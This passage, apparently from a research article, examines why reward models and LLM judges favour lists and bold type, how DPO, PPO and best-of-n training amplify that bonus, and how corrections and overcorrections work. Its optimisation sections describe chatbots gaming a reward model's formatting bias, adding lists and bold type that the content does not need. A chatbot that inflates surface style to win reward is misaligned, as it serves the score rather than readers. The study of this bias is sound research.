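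Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed pairs on which even those three disagreed strongly. This filter is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most raters share. If two answers are equally good and everyone slightly overrates lists, the three ratings that agree most will usually favour the list, and the filter will keep them. High agreement among the remaining ratings is therefore weak evidence that the raters judged content alone.

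Reward models trained on these labels did well when style was a distraction. The best scored 82.4% overall on RM-Bench, where the previous best had scored 70.1% overall and 56.1% in the hard setting. The overall score includes comparisons in which style favours the right answer. Better labels may have raised the score, but the 70-billion-parameter starting model probably did too.

The company that organises the labelling can also affect the labels. One company supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another for prompts in languages other than English. The first group gave more strong preferences and the second more slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies' training could explain this, but easier prompts could too. Likewise, if hurried labels came from one company and careful labels from another, any difference between them could be due to the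 company or the haste.

### An experiment with hurried and careful raters

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign raters from one pool to a hurried or a careful group, have both groups label the same matched pairs, and train one reward model on each group's labels. The hurried group might have 45 seconds per pair. The careful group would have no time limit and would have to answer a question about the content of each response before choosing.

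Zhang and colleagues' list-free dataset would be a good base, because a reward model trained on it showed no preference for or against lists. To repeat the injection experiment with human labels, researchers could add 1,000 matched pairs labeled by the hurried group to one copy of the dataset, and the same pairs labeled by the careful group to another. A writer should compose half the answers as prose and half as lists before anyone converts them, so that the test doesn't just measure a dislike of lists damaged in conversion.

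The three explanations predict different results:

| Main source of the preference | Labels | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters mistake ease for quality | Hurried raters favour lists more | The model trained on hurried labels gives lists a larger bonus |
| Lists help readers | Careful raters favour lists at least as much | The model trained on careful labels gives lists at least as large a bonus |
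| Training creates it | Neither group favours lists much | Both models favour lists more than their labels do |

If hurried raters chose the list 65% of the time and careful ones 57%, about 600 independent labels per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, so 1,000 should be plenty. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, based on more than 100,000 human comparisons, found that attempts to predict people's choices level off at 66% accuracy. Individual labels are noisy, so researchers would have to compare group averages.

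They should also compare the reward models' scores, because both models could choose the list nearly every time. A model that learned the hurried labels perfectly would give lists a bonus of 0.62, and one that learned the careful labels perfectly would give 0.28. Training each model several times would help too, since the preference for bold type differed by 8.5 points between two runs on Zhang and colleagues' filtered data.

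#### When hurry makes lists more useful

A larger bonus from hurried labels wouldn't settle the matter, because a list may really be worth more to someone with only 45 seconds. With b again standing for the list's benefit and m for how much raters overrate it, the difference between the two reward models' bonuses is

(b_hurried − b_careful) + (m_hurried − m_careful).

Comparing the two models cancels out anything that training adds to both, but not a difference in how much the two groups benefit. Researchers could ask both groups to choose on behalf of the same person, such as someone who will read the whole answer and act on it tomorrow. That should reduce the difference, if raters can set aside their own hurry.

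Planting factual errors would give a further check, with the error in the list in some pairs and in the prose in others. Hurried raters would miss more errors in both formats, so counting only how often they chose a list with an error would be misleading.

Suppose hurried raters choose the answer with the error 35% of the time when it is the list and 15% when it is the prose. For careful raters, the figures are 7% and 3%. If raters who spot an error always reject that answer, and errors are equally easy to spot in both formats, then hurried raters miss 50% of errors and careful raters miss 10%, but both groups choose the list 70% of the time when they miss the error. In this example, hurry makes raters worse at checking facts without making them rely more on format.

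The hurried labels would still do more damage, because they would rank a wrong list above correct prose five times as often as the careful labels, even though both groups of labelers liked lists equally. If hurry also made people rely more on how easy an answer was to read, the 70% would rise for the hurried group.

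## What optimisation does with a reward for formatting, and how well corrections work

A small bonus for lists can make a chatbot use them far more often, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and on most prompts adding a list is one of the easiest ways to raise it. A chatbot can put almost any answer into bullets and already does so some of the time, so training has plenty of examples to reinforce. Improving the content is harder. If none of the chatbot's answers about a court ruling is correct, there is no correct answer for training to reinforce. The list bonus also applies to every prompt, while a fact about one ruling improves the answers to very few.

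What holds the chatbot back is a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus η times a measure of that drift. In theory, the chatbot that does best by this standard gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/η),

where π₀ is the starting chatbot and r is the reward. If lists and prose have equally good content, a bonus of β for lists multiplies the odds of a list by e^(β/η).

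Suppose the starting chatbot uses lists in 27% of its answers, and the reward model adds 0.64, the estimate from the Skywork pairs, to the reward for answers with lists. With the penalty weight η at 1, the ideal chatbot uses lists 41% of the time. With η at 0.1, it uses them more than 99% of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but a weak penalty can turn a mild preference for lists into near-universal use of them.

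Many training methods also work in rounds, in which the chatbot writes answers, learns from their scores, and then writes more. A style that was rare at first, such as a bold label on every bullet, can become common after one round and earn even more reward in the next. A fixed set of old answers would contain few examples of that style.

### A best-of-n example

The effect appears even without training. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Here are four answers to one question:

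| Answer | Score for content | Bonus for a list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose A | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Prose B | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Prose C | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| List D | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 |

A has the best content, but D wins because of the bonus. D's content is 0.4 worse than A's, so choosing D is right only if the list is worth more than 0.4 to the reader.

The bonus matters more as n, the number of answers to choose from, grows. Suppose a quarter of the answers are lists, and content scores follow the same bell curve in both formats, with a standard deviation of 1. Without a bonus, the winner is a list 25% of the time. With a bonus of 0.64, it is a list 44% of the time when n is 4, 52% when n is 16 and 60% when n is 64. The top content scores are closer together when n is larger, so a fixed bonus decides the winner more often.

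Zhang and colleagues saw a similar rise with a chat version of Llama 3 and a reward model they had trained to favour lists and bold type. As n grew, the share of selected answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%, and the share with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%.

### What happened in training runs

They also trained chatbots with two common methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO learns from pairs of answers by making the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the reward model's scores and limits how much the chatbot changes in each update.

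For DPO, the chatbot wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite became a training pair. In the offline version, the chatbot wrote all its answers before training. In the iterative version, Zhang and colleagues split 60,000 prompts into three rounds, and the chatbot wrote fresh answers for each. They started from a model that had learned only to imitate example answers, because it used much less formatting than the finished chat version:

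| Chatbot | Answers with lists | Answers with bold type | Maths problems solved | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.0% | 0.4% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 4.2% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6% | 26.9% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

Iterative DPO doubled the use of lists and raised the share of answers with bold type from almost zero to more than a quarter. Scores on school maths and coding changed by only a few points. This fits the idea that format is easier to change than content, although the prompts weren't mainly about maths or code.

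Using answers generated during training seems to affect formatting bias more than the amount of data does. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative chatbot was about as biased as the offline one was after 60,000. PPO, which also scores new answers during training, increased the use of bold type much more than offline DPO did, but increased the use of lists only slightly more.

The chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval also rose, from 10.2% to 33.1% over the three rounds of iterative DPO. Its answers may have improved, but the judge was a GPT-4 model, and adjusting for length doesn't remove a judge's preference for lists or bold type.

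#### More lists without a taste for lists

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used offline DPO to train the finished Llama 3 chat model with four different reward models. All four runs increased the model's use of both lists and bold type, including the run with the reward model that was trained without any formatted examples and had shown no preference for lists on matched pairs.

They conclude that removing formatted examples from a reward model's data isn't enough to stop the bias. But a reward model can be neutral about lists and still make them more common. Suppose the chatbot tends to use lists when its answers are more complete. A reward model that rewards completeness will then pick more answers with lists, and DPO will train the chatbot to write both more complete answers and more lists. Their reward model may also have had a slight preference for bold type, which could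 have contributed to the bias.

A rise in lists during training doesn't prove that the reward was biased, and it could be harmless where lists accompany better content. But the chatbot may also start using lists where the content doesn't need them, and correcting the reward model's preference for lists wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

### Changing what a reward model learns

The right correction depends on the reason for the bonus. If raters mistake ease of reading for quality, developers need to remove that mistake from the labels or stop the reward model from learning it. If training adds a preference that people don't share, developers should reduce the model's preference to the human level. If lists deserve the reward, there may be nothing to correct.

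#### Removing formatted examples

Deleting every training pair that contains a list makes sense if the labels are at fault, whether because lists fooled the raters or because stronger chatbots happened to use more lists. In both cases, the reward model can no longer learn to prefer lists from those labels.

Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of their pairs to remove all lists and bold type. The new reward model was nearly neutral about formatting, but it was worse at judging content. They tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, leaving out pairs where formatting could have influenced the label. Its average over the four categories was 78.4%, down from 84.5%.

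Deletion also removes every example in which a list helped. A reward model trained on the remaining data has no basis for preferring numbered steps in a recipe, except what it kept from pretraining.

#### A separate score for format

A less wasteful approach keeps the data and splits the reward in two. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the reward model produces a quality score and a format score, and is trained so that their sum predicts the preference labels. An extra term in the training objective pushes the correlation between the quality score and the number of list items towards zero, and makes the format score follow that number. Developers can then use the quality score alone.

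The correction cut the share of matched pairs in which the model chose the list from 92.5% to between 54% and 57%, depending on the settings. With the best settings for lists, the RewardBench average was 86.1%, slightly above the uncorrected model's.

Bold type was harder to correct for because it was rare in the data. Many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable, and the RewardBench average fell to 76.1% in one run. Grouping the pairs by whether they contained bold type, and skipping the extra term when a batch had none, brought the average back to 85.6%. A model corrected for both lists and bold type chose lists 53% of the time and bold type 50.5% of the time.

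The method suits labels that mix a real judgement of content with a mistake about format. But if good answers contain more lists, an accurate quality score should correlate with lists, and the extra term treats that correlation as an error. The matched pairs show no sign of a penalty for lists, but the near-neutrality they show is the right result only if lists add no value to an answer.

Developers needn't discard the format score entirely. They could add back part of it, using

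quality score + k × format score,

with k between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the model would keep about half of its original preference for formatting. The right value of k depends on how much of that preference lists have earned.

#### Training on pairs where the formatted answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried counterexamples instead. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as list structure, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original winner as the preferred answer. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

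Across the five features studied, the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5% to 10.0%, and average disagreement with the majority of raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (by 22.8 points) and jargon (by 17.1 points). Results on RewardBench hardly changed.

For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The uncorrected models had favoured structured answers about as often as people did, so there was no excess to remove. The researchers call this overcorrection. The method suits cases where training creates a preference people don't share, which by this measure was true of vagueness but not of lists.

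The effect of adding counterexamples depends heavily on how many are added. If the structured answer wins 655 of 1,000 Skywork pairs in which only one answer is structured, a reward model that uses only format would give structure a bonus of 0.64. Adding 310 pairs in which the structured answer loses would reduce that bonus to zero. Adding about 190 would leave a bonus of 0.2, and adding 1,000 would turn it into a penalty of about 0.72.

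With real reward models, content can also account for why an answer lost, so these counts are only a rough guide. A developer should stop adding counterexamples when the model's formatting bonus reaches the intended size, and checking this requires a separate set of matched pairs. Zhou and colleagues use a similar method for judges and reward models, adding attractive but irrelevant features to rejected answers. They report less bias overall and little loss of general accuracy. But their method carries the same risk if formatting appears only in the worse answers.

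#### Scoring named qualities first

Scoring accuracy, honesty and helpfulness separately gives raters less room to choose by overall impression. This remedy fits the explanation that hurried raters treat a quick feeling of ease as a sign of quality. Developers can use it with people, judges or reward models.

Zhang and colleagues connect it with weaker formatting bias in UltraFeedback's labels and in ArmoRM, a reward model that combines scores for several qualities.

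Neither case is convincing, because a reward model trained on UltraFeedback still strongly favoured lists, and ArmoRM nearly always chose responses with bold type. An attractive layout can raise every separate score, whether a person or a model assigns it, and adding the scores doesn't remove that effect.

Soumik asked automated judges to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict. Their agreement with people on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench improved by at most about 2 points, and GPT-4o's agreement got slightly worse. Formatting can legitimately improve clarity, so a careful judge could follow the instructions and still prefer markdown.

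### Editing a finished reward model

Three methods from 2026 correct reward models without retraining them from scratch. Because they act on the model rather than the labels, they suit preferences that training has produced or enlarged, but they can also remove preferences that came from people.

Sun and colleagues tested the most direct correction, which was to switch off internal features that respond to markdown. On a reward model built on Gemma, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points when the worse answer had the more elaborate style and lowered it by 4.3 points when the better answer had it. Both changes were slightly smaller than the averages for their six Llama-based models.

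Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for individual neurons in two reward models whose activity rose or fell with five surface features, including length, the number of paragraphs and the amount of bold type. They fixed those neurons at their median values when the model scored an answer, which changed less than 2% of the neurons in each model.

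The correction did little for formatting. FsfairX, one of the models, had strongly favoured bold type in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. Its accuracy on RewardBench stayed at 94% when the better answer had more bold type and at 66.67% when it had less. The second group was probably tiny, perhaps three pairs, because every score in it is either 66.67% or 100%. Both models became slightly less accurate when the better answer had fewer paragraphs. The researchers suggest that the corrections for different features may interfere with one another. They didn't test lists.

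#### Choosing the correction for each dataset

*BiasReducer* edits only the last step of a reward model, which turns its internal activity into a score. That step multiplies the activity by a list of weights, w. For a feature such as formatting, the method finds the direction C in which activity changes along with the feature, then replaces w with

w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

Setting λ to 0 changes nothing, setting it to 1 removes the score's dependence on activity in that direction, and values in between remove part of it. The researchers choose λ separately for each feature, making the largest change that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a set limit.

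For each new dataset, the method then selects which features to correct. It ranks length, formatting, confidence and several others by how closely the scores follow them and how much each edit would change the scores. It needs answers but no preference labels. With 100 answers per dataset, it selected the same features as with the full set in 89% of trials.

The test most relevant to formatting uses real votes in which people rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much markdown. Correction raised average accuracy across five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8%, while two methods based on further training reached about 37%. Since 50.8% is about chance, the corrected models had largely stopped following style on these pairs but had not learned to recognise what people preferred.

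Every pair in that test rewards a model for rejecting the longer answer. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so the test can't detect overcorrection. The test also combines length with formatting, and the paper doesn't report how much the formatting edit contributed.

The researchers trained a small Qwen chatbot with the original version of a reward model and with the corrected version. With the original, the average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. With the corrected version, it grew only to 285, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers slightly higher in quality, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. The researchers measured wordiness and flattery but didn't count lists, headings or bold type, so the correction's effect on a chatbot's formatting remains unknown.

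### Changing what an automated judge sees or does

Developers can often correct a judge without changing its weights. The surest way to stop markup from affecting a verdict is to remove it from both answers first. Soumik recommends putting answers into a common format before judging, especially when ranking chatbots that format their answers differently, but this wasn't one of the nine strategies the study tested.

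Stripping formatting before judging makes sense if formatting is seen as a distraction, whatever its source. But a judge who never sees the layout can't credit a useful list of steps or mark down bullets in a letter of condolence. Like Arena's style control, stripping removes credit for formatting whether or not it is deserved.

Removing markup can also penalise lists by accident, because a list without its markup is often poor prose, and a judge might prefer an answer originally written in paragraphs. Asking a language model to rewrite both answers as prose would avoid this, but could change what they claim.

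#### Asking the judge to reason first

The other option is to ask the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict. This should help if the judge favours markdown because of a quick overall impression, since it has to examine the content. In Soumik's study, this reduced the formatting bias of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60.

With ties counted as half a win, markdown still won about 75% of the time with Claude as the judge and 80% with Gemini. The two people in the same study chose markdown 57% of the time on a subset of those pairs. A reward model trained on Claude's labels would learn a markdown bonus of about 1.07 on the Bradley–Terry scale, instead of 1.66. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the preference remains.

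Reasoning can also make a judge more biased towards longer answers. Soumik gave judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. GPT-4o's score for favouring the longer answer rose from −0.04, which is almost neutral, without reasoning to 0.26 with it.

Using a longer prompt that combined reasoning with separate scores, and running each comparison in both orders, had mixed effects on formatting bias. Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.35, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed almost unchanged at 0.74, and Claude's rose to 0.73. But this method produced Claude's best agreement with people on MT-Bench, 69.5% compared with 58.0% for the basic prompt. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could easily end up with one that favours markdown more.

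Reasoning models may not resist formatting bias any better, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps judges resist bias in general. Formatting overturned the smallest share of correct verdicts (12.2%) for Kimi K2 Instruct, which they don't count as a reasoning model. The share was 13.7% for o4-mini and 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models.

### When a correction goes too far

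Suppose a reward model gives lists a bonus of 0.64 and they are worth 0.4 to the reader. The bonus is too high by 0.24. Removing the whole bonus would make the reward for lists too low by 0.4, which is a larger error. In general, removing the whole bonus does more harm than leaving it alone if more than half of it is justified.

RM-Bench gives a way to spot overcorrection, because it tests the same answers with style helping the better one, helping neither, and helping the worse one. A model that ignored style would do about equally well each time. The results below come from Sun and colleagues for the Skywork and Tülu 3 reward models and from Shinoda and colleagues for FsfairX:

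| Reward model and correction | Style favours better answer | Same style | Style favours worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, uncorrected | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Skywork, markdown features off | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Skywork, average markdown signal subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Tülu 3, uncorrected | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tülu 3, its own markdown features off | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
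| Tülu 3, Skywork's markdown features off | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed at medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX, effect of length removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

Subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain text reversed Skywork's format preference, so that it usually scored the plainer answer higher even when that answer was wrong. Its accuracy also fell to near chance when both answers had the same style, so the correction had damaged how well it scored content. Sun and colleagues think this happened because the average difference reflects signs of quality as well as format.

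Their gentler method also went wrong when they used features found in one model to correct another. Switching off Skywork's features in the Tülu 3 model nearly doubled its accuracy when style favoured the worse answer, but accuracy fell by 37.7 points when style favoured the better one and by about 10 when the answers didn't differ in style. They suggest that Tülu had been using some of those features to judge clarity or structure.

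The last row comes from an older method that estimates how much of each score depends on length and subtracts that amount. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, but the model went from favouring the elaborate style to favouring the plain one. Readers would not see this reversal if they were given only the overall figure or only the 30-point gain in the hard setting.

Some released reward models already overcorrect, at least for length. Fein and colleagues gave five models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer (171 words on average) and a long correct answer (477 words on average). An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was long, as expected from a model biased towards length. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, picked the correct answer less often when it was long, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer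 instead.

Fein and colleagues reduced these errors by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity. The same approach worked for expressions of uncertainty and for the order of answers, but not for flattery or for the style of particular language models. They didn't test lists. The approach might work there because bullets are simple to recognise, or it might fail because it's harder to recognise whether bullets suit the question.

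### A correction that depends on the task

A single correction for every prompt can't fix a bonus that is too high for some tasks and too low for others. Let g_t be the bonus a reward model gives lists in task t, and b_t the bonus they earn there. The corrected score for a list is

r_corrected = r − (g_t − b_t).

Prose keeps its original score. In the earlier example of assembly instructions and explanations of a war, the correction adds 0.36 to the score of a list of instructions and subtracts 0.36 from the score of a bulleted explanation. Removing the whole bonus instead would leave instructions 1.0 too low and explanations 0.28 too low, raising the average error from the original 0.36 to 0.64.

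Developers can measure g_t now by scoring matched pairs for each kind of task. To measure b_t, they would need to test how well readers of each version do at the task. Until then, they could use the share of people who choose the list in each kind of task in place of b_t. That would remove any preference added in training but keep the raters' own mistakes.

The existing evidence supports varying the correction by type of answer, but doesn't show by how much. The judges Soumik tested favoured markdown most in technical and factual answers and least in creative writing. If markdown helps readers most in technical answers, the judges' strongest preference could also be the most justified. A method that corrects most where scores follow formatting most closely would then do the most damage where formatting is most useful.

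*BiasReducer* could make this mistake because, although it adapts to each dataset, it measures how much the reward depends on a feature, not whether that dependence is justified. Given a set of assembly instructions, it might select formatting for correction because numbered steps score well. Developers could keep its editing method but choose λ for each task from g_t and b_t.

They would also have to sort prompts by task, and many prompts involve more than one. Someone may ask why a boiler keeps losing pressure and how to refill it, which calls for an explanation followed by steps. A correction could apply to each part of the answer separately, but a reward model usually gives the whole answer one score. If someone explicitly asks for a list or for plain paragraphs, that request should override the correction, because following it is part of the task.
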